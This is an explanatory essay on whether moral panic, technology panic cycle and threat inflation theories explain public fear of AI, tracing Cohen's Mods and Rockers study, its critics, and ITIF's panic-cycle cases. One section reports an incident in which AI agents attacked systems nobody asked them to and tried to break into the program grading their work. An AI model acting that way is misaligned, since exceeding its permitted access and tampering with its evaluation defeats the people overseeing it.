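# Moral Panic, Technology Panic and Threat Inflation as Explanations of AI Fears

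## The three framings and the AI fears they are applied to

Moral panic, the technology panic cycle and threat inflation are three explanations that sceptics give for public fear of artificial intelligence (AI). Sociologists developed the idea of a moral panic to explain outbreaks of public outrage, policy analysts based the panic cycle on the reception of earlier inventions, and security scholars adopted the idea of threat inflation to study how leaders win support for wars. Sceptics who use these explanations examine the people who are afraid, and those who frighten them, before they examine the machines. The choice of label matters in politics because legislators have more reason to act on a fear they consider a sound warning than on one they consider a passing panic.

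### One warning and its reception

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and explained why on the social network X. He wrote that AI firms were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had passed 150 million views by the time *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported the responses. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern generally rose with seniority. In the same month Anthropic's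 chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to improve them more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Officials in Washington were less receptive. One at the Pentagon dismissed Coxon's warning as a doom loop. According to Garance Burke's Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". According to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction.

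These are insults more than theories, but each has a theory somewhere behind it.

A moral panic is an episode in which people come to see a condition or group as a threat to society's values and react out of proportion to the danger. Stanley Cohen gave the sociological term its classic form, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda later set out five criteria for it. In this framing, Coxon is a moral entrepreneur, someone who campaigns for society to recognise and control a condition as a threat. The AI companies, or their machines, are the folk devil, the figure that embodies the threat in the public mind. On this account, the audience's anxieties explain the 150 million views. But in the classical models, outside authorities or conservative establishments drive the alarm. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that anxiety about AI departs fundamentally from this pattern, and Coxon did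 speak from inside the industry he accused.

The technology panic cycle is a four-stage model from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades. Advocates raise the alarm and the press spreads it, until everyday use persuades the public that the risks were smaller than claimed. ITIF's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) lists the printing press, the phonograph and the Cinématographe, an early film camera and projector, among the inventions that went through this cycle. Daniel Castro made a similar argument in his reply to Coxon, the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Castro points out that Elon Musk was warning of catastrophe in 2014 and that Amodei and other company heads signed a statement on extinction risk in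 2023, so only the 10% figure is new. He also recalls older fears that did not come true, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and swallow the planet.

Threat inflation is an attempt by elites to raise more concern about a threat than competent experts with no stake in the outcome would consider justified. Security scholars found it in the US government's case for the Iraq War. Applying the concept to September 2026 means asking what those who gave the warnings stood to gain, the question that opens Burke's report. She points to the November midterm elections and to the stock market listings that the leading AI companies were preparing. Moreno's letter put the valuation under discussion for Anthropic at close to $2 trillion. The explanation fits Coxon himself poorly, since he told the news site Axios that he had left two months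 before his shares would have vested. The suspicion therefore has to fall on the companies, which, by Burke's account, saw his post as a chance to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market.

People who think AI companies are exaggerating the danger disagree about why. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes and rejects three explanations: that warnings of danger advertise the product, since a machine able to kill everyone would seem capable of office work; that talk of extinction distracts from present harms; and that frightened governments will write rules that only big companies can meet.

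| Framing | Field of origin | Who spreads the alarm | Why they do so | What happens to the fear | Policy that its users draw from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral panic | Sociology | Moral entrepreneurs, the press, officials | They believe that society's values are in danger | It subsides, sometimes abruptly, and may leave new laws behind | No fixed policy; some writers on AI ask for measured rules on specific problems |
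| Technology panic cycle | Technology policy | Advocacy groups and critics, then the press | Alarm brings funding and audiences | It fades with familiarity, and the alarmists move on to the next technology | No new laws aimed at the technology until the last stage of the cycle |
| Threat inflation | Security studies | Elites: political leaders, officials and, for AI, company heads | They gain power or money, or support for a policy they already want | It has no set course and can last as long as elites keep it up | Discount interested claims and get a disinterested analysis before acting |

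Only the panic cycle includes a forecast. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), an ITIF affiliate, expects the public to see through the exaggeration once people have used the new tool. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023) therefore advises governments to hold off on any law aimed directly at generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, until the cycle ends. If familiarity does not calm people, that wait will never end. Calling AI fears a panic does not commit a writer to this forecast or to waiting. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) rejects the panic but calls for government action on AI's effects on work and education. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, thinks existing laws, with some modifications, are enough.

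Writers mix the vocabularies of the three framings. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley write of a technopanic, a moral panic about a technology or its use, and list threat inflation among the scare tactics that feed it. They also acknowledge that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics make sober arguments.

### The fears that share one name

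Lind objects to regulating AI as a single thing, because it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, national security and so on. The same objection applies to talk of "AI fear", which covers at least six fears:

- Harm to children from chatbots: a child comes to depend on a chatbot, or follows dangerous advice from it.
- Deepfakes and false information: realistic but fabricated images, voices and text deceive people about what happened or who said it.
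- Job loss: AI takes over paid work faster than the people who did it can find other work.
- Misuse by attackers: criminals, terrorists or hostile governments use AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- A rival state's lead: another country, in American debate usually China, builds better AI first and gains military or economic dominance.
- Loss-of-control risk: advanced AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them.

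The list is incomplete. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) includes bias against women and minorities alongside job loss and misaligned AI. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, including military systems that already kill people.

Misuse and loss of control differ in whether a person intends the harm, and so in the remedy. They are easy to confuse because a cyberattack looks much the same to its victim in either case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ties misuse to the safeguards developers put around a model, and loss of control to how carefully they train it, how well they can see what goes on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

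Fears about loss of control also differ widely in the harm they predict. In his September essay Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about human extinction. A reader can find the botnet plausible and extinction far-fetched. Castro objects to the extinction scenario, which requires a long chain of events. AI must become vastly more capable, come to have goals that conflict with human interests, and gain resources and autonomy. People must fail to notice or contain it, and it must then overcome every remaining barrier. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, complain of bold claims with little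 to substantiate them. They also cite critics who consider the possibility of AI beyond human control scientifically unfounded, or consider talk of it a political manoeuvre.

Sceptics who call AI fear a panic do not all mean the same fear. Borella (2026), writing on the patent-law site Patent Docs, describes a moral panic made up of warnings about lost jobs, misinformation and data centres' energy use. Castro treats disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks as real risks that researchers can measure, and reserves his scepticism for extinction. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argues that people who blindly believe the prophets of extinction miss the real danger, which is economic and social upheaval. So the fears Borella calls a panic are close to the ones Albergotti thinks deserve more worry. A general claim that AI fear is a moral panic cannot be judged true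 or false until its author specifies the fear.

Many people who dismiss one AI fear rely on another, the fear of a rival state. Trump says the "hoax" is for China's benefit, and Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead of worst cases. The fear of a rival state is also disputed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and safety organisations of using both a "purported" arms race and speculative existential risks to shift the level of danger that society accepts.

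### Where AI stands in late 2026

Four years ago AI models could hardly produce a usable line of code. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that by June 2026 they were writing most of the code at the large AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. His September essay adds that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is what Coxon means by "self-improving" in his warning.

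The agents have also caused trouble outside the laboratory. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei cited the incident as a reason to slow down, and wrote that milder cases had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

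AI is also widely used, often without its users noticing. Hilliard and colleagues reported in 2024 that 35% of companies worldwide already used AI and another 42% were exploring it. In September 2026, Burke described it as a major driver of recent American economic growth. Progress is slower for machines that have to move around. Castro notes that self-driving cars still operate within carefully defined conditions and that general-purpose household robots remain limited.

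### Explaining a belief and refuting it

An explanation of a belief about AI describes how people came to hold it, including who told them, what those people wanted, and which older stories made it easy to accept. Showing that the belief is false requires facts about AI.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, James Lewis calls the idea that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact" and immediately turns to explaining, at length, why people voice it. The causes he gives include the memory of nuclear war, a loss of faith that democracies can manage change, and competition for attention in which frightening stories draw bigger audiences. His case that the idea is false is mainly a list of other predicted catastrophes that never came, such as the age of famine that the *New Republic*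 announced in 1964, and he does not discuss how AI systems behave.

Hilliard and colleagues take the steps in the other order. They first cite estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, 0.38% from superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 3% from AI experts, and then ask what drives the fear if those estimates are right. Their main answer is that people know too little about what AI can and cannot do. Castro's chain of assumptions is an argument about the danger itself, so whether it is sound does not depend on Coxon's motives.

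People who think AI is dangerous also offer explanations for why others disagree. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found that six speakers on the pessimistic side attributed inadequate caution to complacency and denial. Some on the other side say that culture has conditioned people to fear AI, that talk of extinction reflects male status anxiety, or that it resembles a new religion.

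The labels both explain a fear and judge it excessive. A moral panic is by definition a reaction that exceeds the danger, and threat inflation is concern beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify, so anyone who applies either term to AI is making a claim about how dangerous AI is. Sceptics and their critics disagree about whether an account of where a fear came from can help support that claim.

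## Moral panic theory from Cohen to its critics

Stanley Cohen developed the theory of moral panic from a case in which the danger was small. In 1964 young people fought at English seaside resorts, and the reaction from the press, police and courts was far larger than the fighting itself. Cohen studied that reaction for his doctoral thesis, which he published in 1972 as *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. He recalled in Vice's *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants* that he spent his days in the clubs and on the beaches, then changed into a suit to interview police and magistrates in the evening. Later sociologists applied the theory to street robbery, child abuse and terrorism, which did more serious harm, and many of the disputes about the theory began with these cases.

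### The Mods and Rockers

The trouble started at Clacton-on-Sea on Easter Sunday. Turner (2024) recounts that the press described an invasion by 1,000 "fighting, drinking, roaring, rampaging teenagers on scooters and motor-cycles" but did not yet sort them into groups. By the Whitsun weekend in May, newspapers were dividing them into two groups who disliked each other, the Mods and the Rockers, and printing headlines such as "Battle of the Beaches".

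Cohen found that the reports exaggerated ordinary offences. Newspapers wrote of a "day of terror" at Brighton, while one journalist conceded that the event was "a little over-reported", according to Sociology Twynham's *deviancy amplification spiral* (2018), a school's guide to the theory. Even accurate figures could mislead. One newspaper reported that visitors to Brighton had hired 8,000 fewer deckchairs over a bank holiday than the year before. According to the study site Media Studies, Cohen attributed the drop to the coldest Easter in 80 years. The miniature railway and the putting green had gained customers.

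Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, identifies four groups in Cohen's account: the mass media, moral entrepreneurs, the "control culture" of police, courts and politicians, and the public. The media mattered most at the start, when they exaggerated events, predicted worse if nobody acted, and made the words "Mod" and "Rocker" stand for menace. Cohen attributed this to journalists' ordinary habits, not to a conspiracy. They routinely look for disruption and explain it with ready-made ideas about what sort of person causes it and why.

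This reporting produced a folk devil, a figure with no good qualities whom everyone could recognise at once. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, stresses that Cohen saw the real source of the panic in adults' mixed feelings about Britain's new affluence, not in the folk devil. The Mods and Rockers seemed to be rejecting what their elders valued.

Police and courts then acted on the danger that the press had described. According to Cavanagh's *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007), police made more arrests and courts convicted more people of public-order offences after Clacton. Concern spread from the resorts to national politics. Legislators toughened a drugs law already under way and introduced another on criminal damage. Cohen thought these measures were as much a ritual as a solution.

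Cohen also argued that the reaction fed the behaviour. He drew on labelling theory, which holds that people treated as deviants may come to see themselves that way and act accordingly. Publicity and arrests would then turn loose crowds into the warring groups that the headlines described, and the new fights would bring more publicity and arrests. Sociologists call this a deviancy amplification spiral. In 1971, Jock Young described a similar loop involving marijuana smokers, in which press outrage pushes the police to search harder, arrests rise, and the higher figures alarm the press again.

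The claim that the panic amplified the young people's deviance is the least secure part of Cohen's study. Critcher reports that this effect proved difficult to demonstrate. Cohen later conceded that amplification does not always follow, and Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds that a panic can also stop or transform the conduct.

Cohen had clearer evidence of a pattern in the reaction, which he suspected was typical but did not regard as inevitable. First, people come to define a condition or group as a threat to society's values. The media present it in stereotyped form, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" man the moral barricades, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. Society then devises ways of coping or, more often, falls back on old ones. Finally, the condition disappears from view, or it gets worse and becomes more visible.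 Some panics are remembered only in folklore, while others lead to changes in the law.

### Experts who speak with one voice

Stuart Hall and colleagues, in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), applied Cohen's model to "mugging", a new name in Britain for street robbery. The panic lasted 13 months and peaked in March 1973, when three Birmingham youths received unusually long sentences for a vicious attack. Hall and colleagues kept the idea of an excessive reaction but stressed agreement among authorities. In a moral panic, police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors perceive the threat in nearly identical terms and seem to talk "with one voice" about its causes and cure.

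*Policing the Crisis* attributes the agreement between officials and the press to the way news is made. Reporters depend on officials, who therefore define the problem first. Newspapers put the official view into their readers' language, then present their own reaction as public opinion. Officials and newspapers each take the other's repetition of their view as confirmation. If this account is right, unanimity among experts is weak evidence of a danger unless they reached their views independently.

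The mugging study also made larger political claims than Cohen's. It argued that the panic helped justify a wider law-and-order campaign during an economic crisis, and that street robberies had not increased. Critics soon attacked the claim about robberies.

### Five criteria and three accounts of origin

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda gave the theory its other standard form in 1994. Cohen had described how a panic develops, whereas they listed five criteria for recognising one. The table follows Critcher's summary of these criteria.

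| Criterion | What it requires | Usual indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Heightened worry about a group's behaviour and its consequences | Opinion polls, media coverage, lobbying |
| Hostility | People regard the group as an enemy of respectable society | Language that casts its members as folk devils |
| Consensus | Society, or a sizeable segment of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault | Breadth of agreement and weakness of organised opposition |
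| Disproportionality | Concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify | Exaggerated or invented statistics; denial that other things do as much harm |
| Volatility | The panic erupts suddenly and subsides as quickly, though the issue may return | A sharp rise and fall in attention |

The consensus in a moral panic can be narrow. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, say that most panics grip particular sectors of society and leave others bewildered. Their examples also differ in how well founded the alarm was. In the "white slave" scare of the early twentieth century, American newspapers warned that Asian conspirators were kidnapping young women into prostitution. Congress passed the Mann Act in 1910, which is still law, yet nobody at the time produced a single case. Methamphetamine, by contrast, is a harmful drug, but claims such as "instant addiction" after one use were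 exaggerated.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda compare three accounts of where moral panics come from. In the grassroots account, anxiety is already widespread among ordinary people, and the press and politicians express it. In the elite-engineered account, a powerful group deliberately stirs up fear over an issue it knows is exaggerated, to distract from problems it cannot or will not solve. In the interest-group account, panics come from the middle ranks of power, such as professional associations, churches and campaigners, who press a cause they may sincerely believe in.

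A scandal in Boise, Idaho, illustrates the suspicion that elites start moral panics. In 1955 the arrest of three men for sex with teenage boys grew into a citywide hunt for homosexuals, in which investigators conducted nearly 1,500 interviews. The journalist John Gerassi later claimed that a group of rich conservatives had started the investigation to discredit a reforming city government.

The American campaign over missing children illustrates the role of interest groups. After the abduction and murder of a boy in Florida in 1981, activists claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year. Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984. Attention faded from 1985 as journalists attacked the figures. The sociologist Joel Best, whose study Critcher summarises, traced the claims to doctors, social activists, local organisations and official agencies.

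Goode and Ben-Yehuda themselves think that elites play a marginal part and that the most effective panics combine popular feeling with middle-class agitation. Rohloff and Wright (2010), in *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, explain that one account is seldom enough because raw anxiety needs somebody to organise it. They also warn that researchers tend to classify each panic as a single type and overlook its complexity.

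The two models also differ on the role of the media. In Cohen's model the media drive events, whereas Critcher found that in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's 1994 book they mostly carry other people's claims. Goode and Ben-Yehuda moved closer to Cohen in their second edition, which added a chapter on the media and called them "perhaps the principal active agent".

### The moral dimension and the symptom

Garland thinks the five criteria omit two essential parts of Cohen's idea: the moral dimension of the reaction, including the soul-searching that goes with it, and the belief that the conduct is a symptom of something larger. The guardians of society in Cohen's study kept saying that it was "not just this" and linked the beach fights to other signs of decline. Garland argues that without these two elements, the criteria leave out the fear that a cherished way of life is in danger.

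Garland's example is the response to a series of fatal shootings in London in early 2007. Tony Blair, then prime minister, insisted that the latest killing was "not a metaphor for the state of British society". Alan Duncan, an opposition spokesman, treated it as one, calling for Britain to be "recivilized" and complaining that it had the most asthma sufferers, the worst linguists and the most premature babies in the European Union. Police figures showed murder and gun crime falling, although Garland notes that murders had risen over the previous two decades. Whether the alarm looks excessive therefore depends partly on the period considered.

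Moral panic theory explains more when it treats a panic as a symptom of an underlying problem, but this claim needs its own evidence. An analyst who traces fear of child abusers to guilt about negligent parenting has to show that the guilt exists and that it caused the outcry. Garland cites the criminologist Paul Rock's complaint that much moral panic research never does so.

### Disputes over proportion

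P. J. Waddington challenged Hall and colleagues' mugging study in 1986, disputing both their reading of the robbery statistics and their judgement of how people ought to respond to violent crime. More generally, he argued that an analyst cannot call a fear excessive without some idea of the appropriate level of fear, and he found none in theories like Hall's.

Without a standard for judging whether a reaction is disproportionate, analysts' sympathies can influence what they call a moral panic. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the claim that child pornography on the internet was a major problem, but concluded that the problem was real and neglected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist asked Jenkins, Goode and another specialist whether the public response was a moral panic. All three declined to call it one, though they noted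 that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland attributes this partly to uncertainty about further attacks, but mainly to their unwillingness to express scepticism amid so much grief. He observes that sociologists rarely apply the term to a moral concern they share.

Defenders answer that difficulty in measuring harm is no reason to stop trying to assess it. Rohloff and Wright quote Critcher's reply that assessing claims about social problems is a core function of social science. Goode points to the LSD scare of the 1960s, where he finds stereotyping, sensational anecdotes and bogus claims that research can expose. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, in *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, separate physical threats from moral ones and argue that sociologists should study both how people define a problem and the actual condition behind it. Garland similarly argues that analysts can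 measure rates of conduct, damage and even the size of some risks, but that measurement cannot settle how much moral outrage an act deserves.

These replies work best when the harm has already happened and someone can count it. White slavery is a good case for the theory because investigators looked for victims and found none. Garland admits that arguments about proportion are hard to resolve when they concern the size of a potential threat, and several AI fears are about potential threats.

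### Divided media and folk devils who answer back

Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued in 1995 that Cohen's model suited an earlier media system. In the early 1960s, a fairly cohesive establishment and a few news outlets could give the impression of a single public reaction. By the 1990s there were youth magazines, rival experts and activists ready to defend the accused. Folk devils could fight back, and some enjoyed the notoriety or courted it for publicity, as certain record producers did. McRobbie and Thornton concluded that politicians, businesses and journalists were constructing moral panics daily, whereas Cohen had thought them occasional.

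Garland accepts much of this. He suggests that many episodes that begin as moral panics now turn into culture wars, in which two groups of comparable strength condemn each other. The label "moral panic" has itself become a tactic in these disputes. Once both sides know the term, politicians can use it to play down a problem as easily as academics can use it for analysis. Hier cites Arnold Hunt's count of variations on the phrase in the British national press, which rose from 11 in 1989 to 89 in 1993.

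The theory survives in a narrower form. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's version requires agreement only within a segment of society, so open opposition does not rule out a panic. But the smaller the segment that counts, the easier it becomes to find a panic anywhere. Hall and colleagues had earlier allowed for conflicts of interest among the state, the press and the public, and asked how a common view emerged from them. Hier objects to treating every sensational story as a moral panic, because printing a story does not prove that readers accept it.

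### Moral panic or risk society

In a more radical proposal in 2001, Sheldon Ungar argued that the anxieties of a "risk society" were displacing moral panics and worked differently in several respects. The sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term for societies preoccupied with hazards that their own industry and technology create, such as nuclear accidents.

In a moral panic, people blame a folk devil, usually from a group with little power. In a risk scare, institutions blame one another until the blame settles on the routine practices of some faceless corporate body. Powerful people start moral panics and direct them at those with less power, whereas claims about risk come from many interest groups, often from the grassroots, and put the powerful on the defensive. Experts' claims carry authority in a moral panic, but in a risk scare they conflict and nobody can resolve the disagreement. Ungar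 also concluded that because the event feared in a risk scare lies in the future, observers have no established facts by which to judge the fear exaggerated.

Cavanagh tested these contrasts on British newspaper coverage of the internet, mainly from 1995 to 2000, and found both patterns in the same stories. The paedophile in the chatroom was an obvious folk devil, but newspapers also blamed internet providers, pornographers and governments. In 1996 *The Observer* singled out a company director as a "key link" in an international paedophile chain. Journalists made the first claims, police and ministers dominated the next phase, and pressure groups with popular support came later. Church and child-welfare spokespeople appeared alongside programmers, and they commented on one another's subjects.

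Cavanagh found the same overlap on proportion. Newspapers wrote about the internet as something always on the verge of happening, which resembles Ungar's risk scares, but Cohen had already made prediction part of his model. She concluded that moral panic and risk are different ways of framing the same social anxieties. She added that Ungar's contrast suits the British tradition of Cohen and Hall much better than the American one, which always gave campaigners and interest groups a large role. Her case shows that the two patterns can mix, but it doesn't show that they must, because child abuse, unlike a reactor fault, is a moral issue from the outset.

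Hier replied to Ungar in 2003 that risk and moral panic were converging. He argued that people increasingly discuss risks in moral terms, so a society full of risks should produce more panics. He later gave the example of drunk driving. Advice to drink responsibly asks individuals to manage a risk, and it relies on the image of a harmful other, the drunk driver. A panic breaks out when an identifiable person or group comes to fill that role. Critcher objects that a theory this broad could cover almost any topic. Garland's compromise is that risk scares start from danger to life and health and moral panics from a threat to a moral code, but a scare that starts with health often ends in questions about how people live.

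### Applying the theory to AI

Some writers on AI have used the concept of moral panic loosely, while others have drawn on the scholarly literature about it. In *They Built What?!*, Magid (2024) compares doomsday predictions about generative AI to centuries of moral panics, and remarks that promoters' hype is just as old. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (Borkowska and colleagues, February 2026) builds on the work of Cohen, Critcher, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda.

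The article's best argument is historical. People feared that machines would dehumanise them or escape control even when the earliest AI programs could do only narrow tasks. In the 1970s and 1980s they feared that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, would replace human judgement. Developers and users responded by limiting each system to a defined field, keeping a person in charge of decisions and adapting the rules on liability. Later fears were about surveillance and manipulation, and privacy law and methods for auditing algorithms followed. On this reading, general alarm has been a poor guide to what would go wrong, and people have dealt with faults through controls designed for each one.

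Borkowska and colleagues also complain that talk of extinction distracts from the present problems of biased data, opaque systems and unclear responsibility. They cite experiments in which AI raised productivity most for less experienced workers, and forecasts in international reviews that it would change more jobs than it eliminated. Much of that evidence dates from 2023, well before AI wrote most of the code at the large AI companies, so it is a weak basis for calling today's fear of job loss excessive.

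The article is weaker on disproportion, the criterion on which the theory depends. It calls the fear of human extinction "clearly exaggerated" without estimating the danger, and according to the abstract it translates the panic into action "rather than adjudicating" it. Its table of panic concerns includes facial recognition that misidentifies people by race, a harm that the article elsewhere treats as documented. The table often separates panic from pragmatism by remedy, with a halt or heavy regulation counted as panic and targeted measures as pragmatism, but a preference between remedies does not establish how large the danger is.

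The paper nevertheless proposes using public alarm to prompt better governance. Cohen also saw some use in alarm, and told Vice that there are good moral panics as well as bad ones. Garland finds the phrase "good moral panic" awkward because "panic" already implies overreaction. He points out that sociologists of moral reaction call reacting too much "panic" and reacting too little "denial", but have never developed a category for a reaction that is about right.

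## The technology panic cycle

ITIF looks to history for the standard that Waddington found missing from moral panic theory. It argues that people have repeatedly feared a new device, then stopped worrying after the harm they expected did not occur. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn turned this observation into a model in *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, a September 2015 ITIF report on privacy fears. In May 2023, Castro and Patrick Grady applied the model to generative AI.

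### How fear rises and falls

Castro and McQuinn borrowed the shape of their model from the "hype cycle", the research firm Gartner's account of how excitement about a new technology rises sharply, collapses and then settles at a realistic level. Castro argued in ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) that most people have learned to see through marketing, but few are as sceptical of warnings. Their model plots public fear over time and divides the curve into four stages.

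| Stage | What happens | Turning point that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting Beginnings | Few people outside the field know the technology, and fear is low | Point of Panic: advocates raise the alarm |
| Rising Panic | The press, legislators and others spread and enlarge the claims | Height of Hysteria: fear peaks |
| Deflating Fears | People use the technology and see its benefits | Point of Practicality: most people no longer believe the alarm |
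| Moving On | The technology is ordinary, and the alarmists turn to a newer one | None: the cycle begins again with the next technology |

According to Grady and Castro, hardly anyone has used a new technology at first, so critics cannot point to actual misuse and the public has no experience to weigh against their claims. ITIF's example is Vall-E, a Microsoft program that generates speech. Microsoft trained it on a public collection of recordings, but the campaign group Access Now claimed that the company had trained it by secretly listening to users of Teams, its video-call service.

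In the second stage, industries that feel threatened often take the lead in spreading fear. Legislators make the fears respectable by repeating them in hearings and draft laws, and journalists make increasingly extreme claims until only the most outrageous get attention. Fear then falls because people use the technology and like it. Scandals and new features still cause "micropanics", but the public is harder to fool by then.

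Grady and Castro name four influences on every panic: elitism, legacy industries, antitech crusaders and the news media. Elites resent tools that let ordinary people make what only elites could make before. Older industries defend their income, as monks did when printing threatened their near-monopoly on copying books. Crusaders need dangers to sell books and raise money. Grady and Castro cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI will kill everyone and whose nonprofit received nearly $15 million from the funder Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. News outlets want readers. These motives are reasons to suspect exaggeration, but a monk protecting his income could still have been right about printing, so each warning needs checking on its merits.

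### Cameras, transistors and radio tags

The earliest case in the 2015 report is George Eastman's portable Kodak camera, introduced in 1888. Older cameras required subjects to hold a pose for over a minute, but a Kodak could capture people unawares. The *Hartford Courant* warned that a sedate citizen could no longer have fun without risking that his Sunday school pupils would see a photograph of it. Newspapers wrote of the "Kodak fiend", who took unflattering pictures without asking. President Theodore Roosevelt told a boy who tried to photograph him that he ought to be ashamed of himself. Empoprise-BI (2015), a blog by an employee of a facial recognition vendor, quotes the report's account at length.

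These critics correctly predicted that people with cameras would photograph strangers. Over time, people came to mind this less and developed manners around using cameras. Castro and McQuinn accept this, writing that attitudes adjust and that social norms discourage many practices that technology makes possible. The Kodak is therefore a better example of people adapting to a technology than of a false prediction.

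The transistor is a better example of a technology that people feared with little reason. In the 1960s some people worried that a stranger could slip a tiny radio into their drink and listen to their conversation, according to *Rob Atkinson of The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation on Innovation* (2015), Through the Noise's notes to a podcast with ITIF's president.

The third case is radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses small tags to identify objects by radio and helps shops track stock. In *The Sky is Not Falling*, his slides for the report's launch, Castro (2015) counted the articles published on RFID and privacy from 2000 to 2015, in two-year periods. Such a count tracks the attention of journalists, who can lose interest because a harm never came or because companies changed their plans. Some companies did change their RFID plans. According to the MIT Press Reader's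 *Radio-Frequency Identification*, the clothing company Benetton ended a trial in 2003 after protests by the campaign group CASPIAN. Walmart also dropped a "smart shelf" that photographed shoppers as they picked up goods.

Henwood (2015) turned this point into a general objection in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post for New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner. Privacy warnings alert businesses and legislators to dangers, and the safeguards that follow make the warnings look unfounded. Henwood mentions the hacking of a Jeep, which researchers staged after their warnings had gone unheeded for years. The objection does not apply to every case, since nobody needed safeguards against radios in cocktails. But where people added safeguards, the absence of harm does not show that the warning was wrong.

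### Books, records and films

Grady and Castro's 2023 report examines three older technologies that, like generative AI, made new kinds of content cheap and plentiful, starting with printed books. In the fifteenth century the abbot Johannes Trithemius defended copying by hand, but fear stayed low while printing was rare. ITIF puts the Point of Panic in the early nineteenth century, when faster presses lowered prices and the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge complained that every self-appointed judge could now pass verdict on books. By the 1880s American newspapers were blaming cheap "dime novels" for boys who ran away from home. One paper attributed a 16-year-old girl's suicide to "sentimental novels", although her father had forbidden her to receive attention from young men. The hysteria subsided as more people learned to read and prices kept falling.

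On this dating, the first stage lasted more than three centuries for books. For the Kodak it lasted less than a year, because the *Courant* printed its warning in the summer of 1888. The stages may follow a regular order, but their length varies too much for a legislator to use the model to predict how long a given panic will last.

Recorded sound produced fears about both morals and jobs. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for murder, suicide and "bodily ailments", and a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro think racism towards Black music fed this part of the panic. Musicians feared unemployment. In 1930 their American union failed to get regulators to limit the playing of records on the radio, and in 1942 it banned its members from recording. A poll found that 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union. The union wound down the ban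 in return for royalties.

Grady and Castro call the musicians' fear unfounded because records did not replace live shows. Yet they also say the fear faded after a settlement that gave musicians a share of the records' earnings. The Pessimists Archive, which usually sides with ITIF on such matters, acknowledges in its history of automation fears that recorded sound visibly affected musicians and that this helped corroborate wider worries about machines taking jobs.

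Film is the most awkward of the three cases for ITIF's advice, because governments intervened early. In 1907, Denmark's justice minister told police chiefs to act against pictures likely to corrupt the young. The British Board of Film Censors had two rules in 1913 and seven by 1926. Birmingham and Kent banned the gangster film *Scarface* in 1932. In 1916, the Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, blamed films for much juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he held the office again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

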